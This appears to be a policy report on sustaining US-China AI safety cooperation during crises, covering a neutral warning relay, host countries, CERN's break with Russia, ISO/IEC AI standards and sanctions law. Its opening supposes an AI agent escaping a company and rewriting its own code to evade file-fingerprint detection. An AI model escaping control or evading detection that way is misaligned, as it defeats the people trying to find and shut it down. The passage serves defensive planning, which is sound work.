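A counterpart to the committee for AI safety could pass warnings between the United States and China when their officials were not speaking, and store safety data that neither wanted to give the other directly. The most useful practice for it to copy might be the tracing agency's matching of lists with enquiries.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company. The company sends the relay digital fingerprints of the agent's files, short codes that identify each file without revealing its contents. A Chinese power company finds an unfamiliar program and sends its fingerprint too. If two fingerprints match, the relay alerts both governments and forwards the instructions for shutting the agent down. Neither side sees the other's unmatched entries, so the Chinese company would not have to tell Washington about every intrusion it found. A serious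 weakness of this method is that changing even one character of a file changes its fingerprint, so an agent that rewrote its own code could avoid a match. The relay would then need descriptions of the agent's behaviour, which reveal more about both the agent and the victim.

Reciprocity is weaker here than with prisoners. Both countries run networks that the other's AI could damage, and both would want a warning. But a government wants its captured soldiers back for as long as they are held, which gives the other side lasting leverage, whereas a warning provides no leverage once the relay has delivered it. Each government therefore has a reason to keep sending warnings only if it expects further accidents on the other side. Withheld warnings are also harder to notice, because a power company may never learn that an agent entered its network, while a family knows that a soldier is missing.

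War would weaken reciprocity further. A government gains little by hiding a prisoner's name, but it might be glad that its stray agent was damaging enemy factories. It could also relabel the accident as a military operation, much as Germany relabeled the Polish soldiers, which would take it outside the relay's rules. The relay therefore looks much more promising for a diplomatic freeze or sanctions than for a war between the two countries.

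Confidentiality raises a different problem, because AI accidents can harm people in countries outside the exchange. A flaw that both governments know about might also be present in hospital software in India or Kenya. If the relay kept the flaw secret to protect its access, it would repeat the mistake of 1942, when the committee put prisoners whose governments could bargain for them ahead of people with no government to do so.

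A fixed deadline for publication, as used in software security, is a partial answer. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes them after 45 days, even if the manufacturer has not fixed them. An AI relay could work to a similar deadline, but warn every country immediately if an agent was already spreading. It could publish what defenders need without naming the company or the victim. Some governments would share less information with it as a result, but its staff would at least not have to decide whether to disclose a report while under pressure from their host government.

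Storing sealed data would be risky. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers containing personal data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families. A store of dangerous AI test results would attract more capable attackers. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping each report themselves and depositing only its cryptographic fingerprint. In a later dispute, they could produce the report and show that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint would not prove that the tests were honest, just as an ICRC delegate's tour of Theresienstadt did not show how its inmates lived.

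The Center for American Progress' "AI red phone" and Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue would connect the two governments directly, so neither is a plan for a neutral relay. The Paris Call doesn't offer one either. A detailed proposal would have to specify who appoints the relay's staff, how the relay checks that a warning is genuine, what protects its files from courts and intelligence agencies, and when it must publish.

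It would also have to specify who runs the relay. The ICRC would be a poor choice, even though many governments already trust it. It has little expertise in advanced AI, and it could lose access to prisoners if either side accused it of passing on intelligence about computer networks. A separate organisation would have to earn that trust itself. The ICRC had worked with governments for fifty years before it opened its prisoner-of-war agency in 1914, so an AI relay would need to start handling routine messages well before a crisis.

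## Whether a neutral country can host AI safety work for both sides

A relay for AI warnings, a regular conference, or a joint laboratory would need a host country that both Washington and Beijing accept. A country that suits one of these projects may not suit the others, because their requirements for a host are very different.

| Service | What the host provides | What it needs from the two rivals |
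|---|---|---|
| Meeting place | Visas, rooms, security and discretion | Permission for their citizens to travel |
| Go-between | Diplomats on call, with secure lines to both capitals | Consent from both, which either can withdraw |
| Permanent seat | Premises, legal immunities, long-term money and computers | A founding agreement, staff, chips, software and access to AI models |

### A place to meet

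A country doesn't have to be neutral to host a meeting. During the tariff dispute of 2025, American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and three of those cities are in NATO countries. The negotiators mainly needed somewhere outside their own countries. By September 2026 they no longer needed even that, and held talks on trade and AI at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to The Korea Times.

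Hosting is also cheap. Switzerland will hold the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. A workshop for forty experts would cost far less.

However, a good venue can't make up for other problems with the talks. The first official US-China AI dialogue met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. A host can't supply either government with agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results. Without such agencies, Asia Society argues, support from a government's leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

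### What Singapore has achieved

Singapore has the best recent record of getting scientists from both sides to work on the same document. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. On 26 April, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had wrongly suggested "that people don't agree about AI safety".

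*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) records the participants' agreement to divide the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors gain by sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Its examples are some kinds of verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, although they thought evaluations were riskier to share than the other two.

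The Consensus is an agreement about what to study and does not commit anyone to fund a project, share a result or hold back a model. Contributors gave their views as individuals. China Focus counts 88 signatories. The Americans included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while the Chinese came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. The contributor list includes no large Chinese AI company and no US federal agency.

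The follow-up meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, filled the first of these gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei beside those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The host's inclusion of Huawei alongside American companies is notable because Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The list still names no US federal agency.

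The 2026 document also adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures that prevention misses, and recommends shared reporting of serious incidents. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

It is less clear how much joint research has followed. Singapore's digital minister opened the second meeting by welcoming offers of money for the projects that the Consensus had prioritised, and hoped they would take the group "from dialogue to action" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). So the joint projects were still largely a hope a year after the first meeting.

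Singapore's other advantage is that companies from both countries already work there. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories in the city and that the Chinese company Tencent has expanded its investment. But Singapore has never promised to stay out of every dispute. It imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022 and joined the American-led Pax Silica group in December 2025. China has kept sending scientists there since then, so Beijing evidently doesn't demand strict neutrality of a conference host.

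### Switzerland as a go-between

A go-between needs more trust than a conference host, because each side has to rely on it during a crisis. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, the Swiss embassy in Tehran delivered a message from Washington to Iran's foreign ministry. Switzerland could do this within hours because both governments had long accepted it as the representative of American interests in Iran.

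Russia refused Switzerland the same role in 2022. Ukraine had broken off relations with Moscow and wanted Switzerland as its "protecting power" in Russia, mainly so that Ukrainians there could get consular help. On 10 August a Swiss foreign ministry spokesman said the talks with Ukraine were complete but the arrangement needed Russia's consent, according to European Pravda's *Switzerland Agrees to Represent Ukraine in Russia, but Moscow Hostile* (2022). Russia's foreign ministry refused the next day, saying Switzerland had joined "illegal Western sanctions", according to Swissinfo's *Russia says Switzerland cannot represent its interests in Ukraine*.

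Switzerland still considered itself neutral after adopting most of the European Union's economic sanctions. FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026), a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, gives the main duties of a neutral state in wartime: to stay out of the fighting, give neither side military support, keep its territory closed to both, and treat them equally over private exports of military equipment. The list doesn't mention economic sanctions. But a country's legal neutrality does little to help it act as a go-between if one side won't deal with that country.

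On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of Swiss voters rejected the Neutrality Initiative, which would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war unless the United Nations had adopted them. Because the United States and China can both veto UN sanctions, the initiative would in practice have protected each of them from Swiss sanctions in a war. Chinese planners still have to assume that Switzerland might follow the European Union if the EU sanctioned China over Taiwan.

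Even so, Geneva has kept most of its value as a seat of international bodies. Russia still takes part in UN agencies there, and the Red Cross committee still passes letters between Russia and Ukraine from its Geneva offices. An organisation with its own legal standing seems able to keep working after a belligerent stops trusting the host government. The United States and China both have permanent missions in the city, so their officials could meet there during a freeze without travelling. In summer 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Brookings, 2026).

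The United Arab Emirates is the strongest Gulf candidate. It did not join the sanctions on Russia, and it has since brokered exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine. It will host the AI summit in 2028, after Switzerland, according to Swissinfo (2026). An employee of G42, the country's main AI company, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. This record suits the country to hosting meetings or carrying messages, but it is far from a proposal to put a US-China safety body in Abu Dhabi. G42 has also moved towards the American side. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

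### How CERN broke with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, is the obvious test case for a permanent site. European governments created it through a treaty that took effect in 1954. Under the treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and agreements with its host countries protect its premises and staff. Its formal collaboration with Russian institutes began in 1967 and continued through more than twenty years of the Cold War.

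On 8 March 2022, within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN's governing Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it stopped joint events and stopped Russian and CERN scientists from serving on each other's committees. It also endorsed the management's suspension of exchanges of money, materials and staff. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records these steps.

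The final break took much longer because Russia's cooperation agreement ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one party gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let it end on 30 November 2024. Meduza (2024) reports that scientists from Russian institutes who already held passes could keep working until that day.

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 90 found posts at European or American institutions and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year. CERN and its partners also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia had paid toward running costs, and 50 million francs' worth of Russian equipment and other contributions. The agreement's fixed term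 gave people time to find work and hand over their tasks, but it didn't save the collaboration.

The Council kept one link, to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, and a CERN spokesman told Swissinfo that the Council had made an exception because the institute is international. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the Council, objected that Russia dominates it. Russia does provide nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. CERN and JINR can't start new projects together, and only scientists already involved with CERN can take part, so the cooperation will shrink as they retire.

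The treaty protected CERN, which kept running despite losing money and colleagues, but it did not protect Russia's place there because Russia had never been a member. Russia was an observer with a contract that could expire, and it had no vote when the members discussed what to do about its participation. Switzerland's neutrality made little difference because CERN's Council makes the decisions, and most of the Council's members were supporting Ukraine.

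### A "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different plans. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared Europe's planned AI computing centres to CERN, but those centres are meant to help Europe compete. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends CERN as a model for countries that want common AI rules and shared systems for testing models. Neither plan would automatically give the United States and China a place to work together.

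To keep both rivals in a laboratory during a rupture, the founders would have to make both full members and require each one's consent to its own suspension. CERN's membership is the wrong model for this, because a European-owned laboratory that admitted Chinese scientists under a five-year agreement could end their access as lawfully as CERN ended Russia's. However, a member that could not be suspended against its will might use the laboratory to gather intelligence or might obstruct its work. The founders could limit the damage by letting a majority decide budgets and projects, so that each rival could veto only its own suspension.

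CERN's ban on military work would be harder to copy. People who test AI for hacking ability would often have to argue about whether their work was military, which particle physicists at CERN seldom have to do. The ban also didn't settle the dispute about Russia, which concerned what Russian institutes did at home. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, objected to cooperating with institutes that supported the war and did military research. Critics in Washington would raise the same objection to cooperating with Chinese universities that work for the People's Liberation Army.

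A treaty laboratory also has little political support now. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September 2026 agreement with China by rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" over AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He did support continued dialogue, which a conference host can provide.

### Neutral in law, dependent in fact

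The harder problem is that advanced AI depends on things the rivals control. CERN's founders could build their own accelerators with parts from many countries, but an AI laboratory in Geneva or Singapore would probably use chips from the American company Nvidia, rent cloud services from American firms and study models owned by American and Chinese companies. Teo warned more generally that countries may come to rely on systems "that they do not control and cannot fully inspect".

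Washington has already shown how it could use this control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The same month it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American export controls. A neutral laboratory that bought chips from both the United States and China, to avoid relying on just one of them, could therefore violate those controls.

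Software is another weak point. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that he then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The court's treaty and legal immunities could not guarantee its email service.

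Both China and the United States can refuse to let their scientists travel or their companies share unreleased models. But the United States has more control over advanced chips, so a neutral host would depend on it more than on China. That gives Beijing a reason to distrust any laboratory full of American equipment, even if its staff are neutral.

### What a dependent host can still do

The best reply is that most useful safety work needs little of this technology. Experts can agree on definitions, compare testing procedures and review old incidents on ordinary laptops. A relay that matches the fingerprints of suspicious files needs a few well-protected servers, which its staff could buy outright and run on open-source software. The US government could make replacements harder to get, but it couldn't easily switch off servers the relay already owned.

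Testing models takes more computing power, though far less than training them. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an openly published language model, in 2025. It could also test any model available for download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a neutral laboratory could learn much without any company's permission. But the best downloadable models are Chinese. Unless American companies volunteered their closed models, the laboratory would mostly find faults in Chinese AI, and Beijing would soon question its neutrality.

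Testers could instead go to the models. Singapore announced in May 2026 that it would accredit independent AI testers, to show buyers which ones they can trust. If it extended the scheme abroad, accredited teams in California and Shanghai could follow the same procedure at home and send only their results to Singapore, so no model or test question would cross a border. Each side would still have to trust the other's team. Bengio and colleagues hope hardware could eventually reduce the need for that trust by letting a company or state prove it had kept a commitment without revealing its secrets. They list this as a research priority, so a host can't rely on it yet.

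## Whether international standards bodies stay out of political disputes

Test teams in California and Shanghai can follow the same procedure only if someone has written one that both countries accept. International standards bodies write such documents for everything from screw threads to encryption, and American and Chinese engineers sit on many of the same committees. The engineers kept meeting during the two years when their governments held no official talks on AI.

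### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. Each country has one member at ISO. China's is a government agency, but the American one, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation. A US president therefore can't take the country out of ISO simply by signing an order, as he could with many United Nations agencies.

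A national body that wants a say in a subject joins the committee as a participating member, which obliges it to vote. A standard then goes through up to five stages:

1. A member or working group proposes a project, and the participating members vote on whether to start it.
2. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a working draft. For information technology, the American ones come through advisory groups listed in INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups*.
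3. The committee may circulate the draft for comment and revise it until there is consensus. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so it doesn't require unanimity.
4. All ISO members get 12 weeks to vote on the result. Under the rules of ISO, it passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
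5. If the committee wants one, members hold a final two-month vote. ISO then publishes the standard.

If 30 participating members vote, 20 have to approve, so neither the United States nor China can defeat a draft alone, as either could in a body that needs unanimity. A determined member can still slow the drafting by objecting, because the committee has to try to reconcile that member's views with everyone else's.

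The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), successor to the telegraph union that outlasted two world wars, also writes standards, but it is based on a treaty and its 194 members are states (O'Grady, 2026, *ITU meeting in Qatar to address digital opportunities and challenges*). Governments elect its leaders and can use their votes to punish each other. In 1965 they excluded South Africa from a conference because of apartheid. IEEE, an association of engineers based in New York, has no seats for countries. Individuals take part in some of its standards projects, and companies and other organisations take part in others.

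### The joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, members agreed to create it in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, is chair until the end of 2027. SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020, and ISO now counts 59. The main ones for AI safety are these:

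- ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing the risks of AI.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, duties and reviews through which an organisation keeps control of its AI. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.
- ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with controllability, or how people can monitor an automated system and take control back from it. It comes closest to the problem of misaligned AI, and Chinese experts led the work.

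Singapore has proposed another standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to test generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026. Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including Americans and Chinese, to attend (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

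China takes the committee seriously. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, counts more than 100 Chinese experts registered with SC 42. Chinese experts chair its working groups on data and on computing methods. They have led six published standards and are leading five more, including guidance on the risks of generative AI. Americans hold the committee's top two posts but have led fewer projects than that would suggest, though the posts give them influence over the agenda.

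SC 42 held its eleventh full meeting in April 2023 and its seventeenth in April 2026. It kept to two meetings a year, which is good evidence of continuity.

### Why politicians might leave the committees alone

Much of this work is too technical to interest politicians. In 2022, for example, SC 42 was working on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Reporters seldom attend the meetings, so a government would get little publicity by withdrawing its experts. Companies employ many of the experts, and they also have a reason to keep the committees going because they want to sell the same product everywhere.

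Standards are also voluntary, so a government that dislikes one can ignore it instead of disrupting the committee. This protection is limited because governments often write standards into law, and world trade rules encourage them to base their technical regulations on international standards. Companies whose methods become the standard can gain a great deal, and so can their countries. Governments therefore have reason to fight for influence in the committees, but they could also lose a lot by leaving.

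### Huawei and American export law

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to give Huawei goods, software or technology covered by the export rules. On 29 May, IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reports that on 30 May the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division.

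IEEE reversed itself within days. Its president later explained in IEEE Spectrum that it had asked volunteers only to keep Huawei employees out of confidential peer review while it sought legal advice from the US government. The government answered on 31 May, and IEEE lifted the restrictions. The president apologised for "any miscommunication". South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* puts more weight on the backlash from Chinese scientists. Their protests may have sped up the process, but IEEE could not safely back down until it had the US government's answer. IEEE had no quarrel of its own with Huawei but feared breaking the law of the United States, where it is based.

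Standards work took much longer to recover. Companies weren't sure what their engineers could say in a meeting with Huawei's, and some engineers stopped dealing with Huawei there. Huawei's own engineers could go on making proposals. The Commerce Department then wrote an exception and widened it in stages:

| Date | What American companies could share for standards work |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | A temporary licence covered some work with Huawei on 5G mobile networks |
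| June 2020 | Certain low-level technology, with Huawei and its affiliates |
| September 2022 | Software as well, and some encryption technology, with other companies on the Entity List |
| July 2024 | Certain technology and software, with any company on the list, if the standard is public or meant to become so |

*Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) gives the early history, and WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* describes the 2022 changes. The 2024 rule goes further than the earlier ones by taking standards-related exchanges outside the export regulations altogether (Hogan Lovells, *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions*, 2024).

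Washington did this out of self-interest. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024), the department did not want export controls to "impede or jeopardize" American participation in standards bodies. This supports the explanation that best fitted the polar bodies, which is that governments stay when they would lose something by leaving. But the department took thirteen months to issue the first lasting rule and five years to reach the present one, and it could narrow the exception again without asking Congress.

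The publication condition matters most for AI safety. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) notes that the exchange must serve a standard that is published or intended for publication. An American engineer may therefore be able to explain a general method for testing a model to a colleague from Huawei. The exception does not cover test questions about weapons or hacking that must stay secret. It also applies only to export controls, and sanctions law has separate exceptions.

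### How the bodies treated Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European and worldwide bodies went different ways:

| Body | What it did in 2022 |
|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Suspended cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian standards bodies and cut off their experts' access |
| CEPT, the European association of postal and telecommunications authorities | Suspended both countries' membership |
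| ISO | Kept Russia as a member but postponed technical meetings that Russia led |
| IEC | Kept Russia as a member, and Russia agreed to suspend the committee work it led |
| ITU | Kept Russia as a member, but governments did not re-elect it to the ITU Council |

Russia had never been a full member of CEN or CENELEC, so the two bodies suspended a cooperation agreement rather than its membership. CEPT suspended the memberships of Russia and Belarus, with 34 replies in favour and one abstention, according to ICQ Podcast's *Russia and Belarus Suspended from CEPT membership*.

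In *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*, Mujica (2022) told members on 8 March that ISO, with the Russian member's agreement, had postponed the Russian-led meetings. Some members wanted more, including Standards Australia, which thought ISO and IEC should condemn the violence and support efforts to stop the invasion, as Pump Industry reported. Two weeks later, Mujica (2022) wrote that ISO would remain an "open and neutral platform" and that each country had to work out what its own sanctions required. ANSI was advising Americans that they could attend meetings with Russian experts if the process was open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. European Commission officials had said informally that Europeans could attend too.

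Germany's standards body, DIN, stopped selling standards to Russia, but its experts could still write new ones in the same room as Russians (DIN, 2022). In September a Russian delegation attended ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi. The delegation's leader said Russia had kept its access to standards and its right to chair committees (Russian Standardization Institute, 2022), though that doesn't mean the postponed meetings had all resumed.

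The work on AI continued. SC 42 held both of its 2022 meetings online because of the pandemic, so members did not have to decide whether to travel and sit beside Russian delegates. Russians attended the November 2025 meeting of its parent committee, JTC 1, in Chengdu, China, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists Russia, China and the United States among the participating members for the committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo.

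European and worldwide standards bodies differed much as the Arctic Council and the Antarctic commission did. CEN and CENELEC, whose members were nearly all on one side, acted in line with European Union sanctions. ISO had members on every side, and by leaving sanctions to each country, it avoided a vote on the war that might have split it.

Russia was an easy case, though, because the committees could manage without it. It initiated only four international standards in 2021, which Russian officials called their best result since the Soviet Union. If ISO responded the same way to a crisis between the United States and China, by postponing all meetings that either country led, SC 42 would stop altogether, because Americans hold both its chair and its secretariat.

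### Rivalry inside the committees

American and Chinese delegates already disagree openly. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) recorded American and British objections to a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models. The committee supported a Chinese editor for the standard. Seven countries abstained. The proposal went to a vote anyway, and the project is now under way. At the Chengdu meeting, the United States, Britain and Japan questioned the scope of a Chinese-chaired committee on brain-computer interfaces. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that a working group would clarify the scope. These disputes are partly political, but the delegates raised them as procedural objections and nobody walked out.

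The US and Chinese governments both seem to want more influence in standards bodies. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU. In January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations but kept it in the ITU. In November the ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term unopposed with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) quotes a Chinese industry ministry official urging experts to align with international standards and promote Chinese ones abroad.

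Checking products against standards is more exposed to political disputes than writing the standards, because it requires on-site inspectors and official approval. ANSI reported in its China news for 2026 that China had suspended follow-up inspections at US-based factories for China's compulsory product mark. ANSI still made its annual visit to China that year.

Even if SC 42 survives, its members may stop using the same text. China is leading the committee's guidance on generative AI risks while preparing a national standard on the same subject, and experts from Alibaba Cloud are working on both. One of them told the Chinese committee that the national version would borrow the international framework but change the technical content too much to count as an adoption. Many of his colleagues wanted to publish the national version first. At the same event, a Chinese standards official, Yang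 Lei, described a move towards a "closed-loop" AI industry, with chips, models and testing methods all made in China. Separate testing methods could make countries' results impossible to compare, even if they define "risk" identically.

### What standards could preserve through a freeze

Standards bodies are too slow to keep up with new dangers. An old ISO planning guide allows three years for an ordinary project and two for an accelerated one. The controllability standard shows that this is realistic. SC 42 agreed in spring 2021 to hold a vote on starting it and published it in 2024, by which time ChatGPT had come out.

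International standards bodies also mostly regulate process. A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 by assessing its risks, assigning responsibility and keeping records. The standard doesn't limit how capable a model may be at hacking or specify test results that would forbid its release. Companies and governments that disagree about such limits can still agree on how to keep records, which helps explain why the standard exists. SC 42 is also unsuitable for sharing secrets because it includes experts from dozens of countries, and a 12-week vote is too slow for an emergency.

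The committees can keep alive the common language that other channels need. Definitions would probably last best, because they change slowly. Free access is one precaution against sales bans like Germany's refusal to sell standards to Russia, since a ban during a freeze or sanctions does much less harm if anyone can download the text. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard available free of charge.

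Standardizing test methods would be more valuable. A standard could specify how testers choose their questions, how many attempts they give a model, what tools it may use, and how they report uncertainty, without including any dangerous questions. Singapore's proposal is a reasonable start. The standard would need regular revision, and the two countries' versions might drift apart during a freeze, but engineers would at least know which edition each result came from.

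The fixed message format for incident warnings could also become a standard, though governments would still decide when to send a warning and through which office. Washington and Beijing shouldn't wait three years for that standard. They could agree on a short form now, use it in drills, and then give SC 42 the tested version to publish and maintain.

For any of this to continue in a serious crisis, SC 42 would need a substitute secretariat and chair from a country outside the dispute. Singapore, which has already hosted the committee, is an obvious candidate. Members would have to approve the arrangement while the Americans and Chinese were still willing to vote for it.

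## How far the law protects contact between scientists in adversary states

American engineers can discuss a draft standard with Huawei because the Commerce Department wrote an exception for such work. Most conversations about AI safety take place outside standards committees, so scientists must rely on older, more general exceptions. Such exceptions, called legal carve-outs, are written into sanctions, export-control or wartime law to keep a named activity lawful. The United States has several that cover science. They protect open publication fairly well but do much less for researchers who want to share something too dangerous to publish.

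### Laws that can make a conversation illegal

| Kind of law | What it can forbid | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Money, goods or services for listed people and organisations, or for a whole country | Helping a scientist at a sanctioned institute to improve a paper |
| Export controls | Passing on controlled software or technical knowledge, even in conversation | Explaining to a Chinese colleague how to build a hacking tool |
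| Research-security rules | Certain foreign posts and partnerships for people with public grants | Taking a paid position at a Chinese university without declaring it |
| Secrecy law | Disclosing classified information | Describing the results of a classified hacking test |
| Trading-with-the-enemy law | Unlicensed business or communication with people in an enemy country | Emailing a warning to Beijing during a declared war |

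Research-security rules seldom ban a conversation outright, but they can make it risky. The Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022) prosecuted several academics for hiding Chinese ties. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) says the programme ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Mengye Ren of New York University told the magazine that people now worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university.

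### The Berman Amendment

Presidents impose most American sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. *Presidential authorities*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the president from using that act to restrict several things, including personal communication, by post, telephone or other means, that transfers nothing of value. A phone call about an escaped AI agent would probably be exempt, although a prosecutor could argue that good technical instructions have value.

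The broadest exception is the Berman Amendment, which in 1988 covered publications, films, photographs and "other informational materials". In 1994 Congress widened it to information in any format or medium, whether commercial or not, and added an exception for ordinary travel. Because Congress removed these subjects from the president's authority, the Treasury can't suspend the exceptions when relations get worse.

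The amendment doesn't cover acts that the espionage laws forbid, or information under export control for reasons of nonproliferation or counterterrorism. The text still defines that information by reference to export provisions that Congress repealed in 2018, so exactly what is excluded is uncertain. The amendment also restricts only the president's sanctions powers, so it doesn't limit the export controls that the Commerce Department runs under a different law.

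### The dispute over editing Iranian papers

In 2003 IEEE, the engineers' association, asked the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) whether IEEE journals could edit papers from Iran. OFAC replied on 30 September that the journals needed a licence to do so. In an extract from the letter published by Suber (2003), OFAC argued that reordering paragraphs or correcting grammar could produce a "substantively altered or enhanced product". OFAC thought the Berman Amendment covered only finished works, and that improving an unfinished one was a service to someone in Iran. Journals could therefore publish Iranian papers without a licence only if they left them unedited.

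According to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*, a few publishers adopted restrictions like IEEE's, but most kept editing because they believed the amendment protected it. Berman, who wrote the amendment, agreed with them. In March 2004 he told OFAC that its restrictions were "patently absurd". He argued that editing was an integral part of peer review and therefore incidental to publishing.

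In a letter to IEEE on 2 April, OFAC (2004) relaxed its position and accepted peer review, because reviewers only point out problems and the author decides what to change. It also accepted copy-editing, but it still regarded collaboration that led to co-authorship as a banned service and warned that export controls continued to apply.

IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* reported that IEEE could resume all normal publishing. *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement*, from the writers' organisation PEN America, objected that OFAC still excluded works that were not "fully created", and that publishers whose methods differed from IEEE's had no assurance. The remaining ban on co-authorship mattered more for joint research than the concession on grammar did.

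Publishers and writers sued that autumn. In December 2004 the Treasury issued OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations*, which created a general licence for each of the three countries, allowing a class of publishing transactions without individual applications. The Iranian version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, lets Americans collaborate on written works and make substantive edits. It excludes software development and publishing with the Iranian government, but it doesn't count universities and research institutes as part of the government. An American and an Iranian could therefore co-write a paper about testing AI models, but they would need separate permission to write the testing software.

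### Licences the Treasury can suspend

OFAC's *General License G* (2014) allowed American universities to make student exchange agreements with Iranian ones, pay scholarships, recruit teachers and offer some online courses. American students could do non-commercial research at Iranian universities, but graduate students could do so only in the humanities, social sciences, law and business. An American doctoral student in computer science would have needed a separate licence to do research there, even when relations were better.

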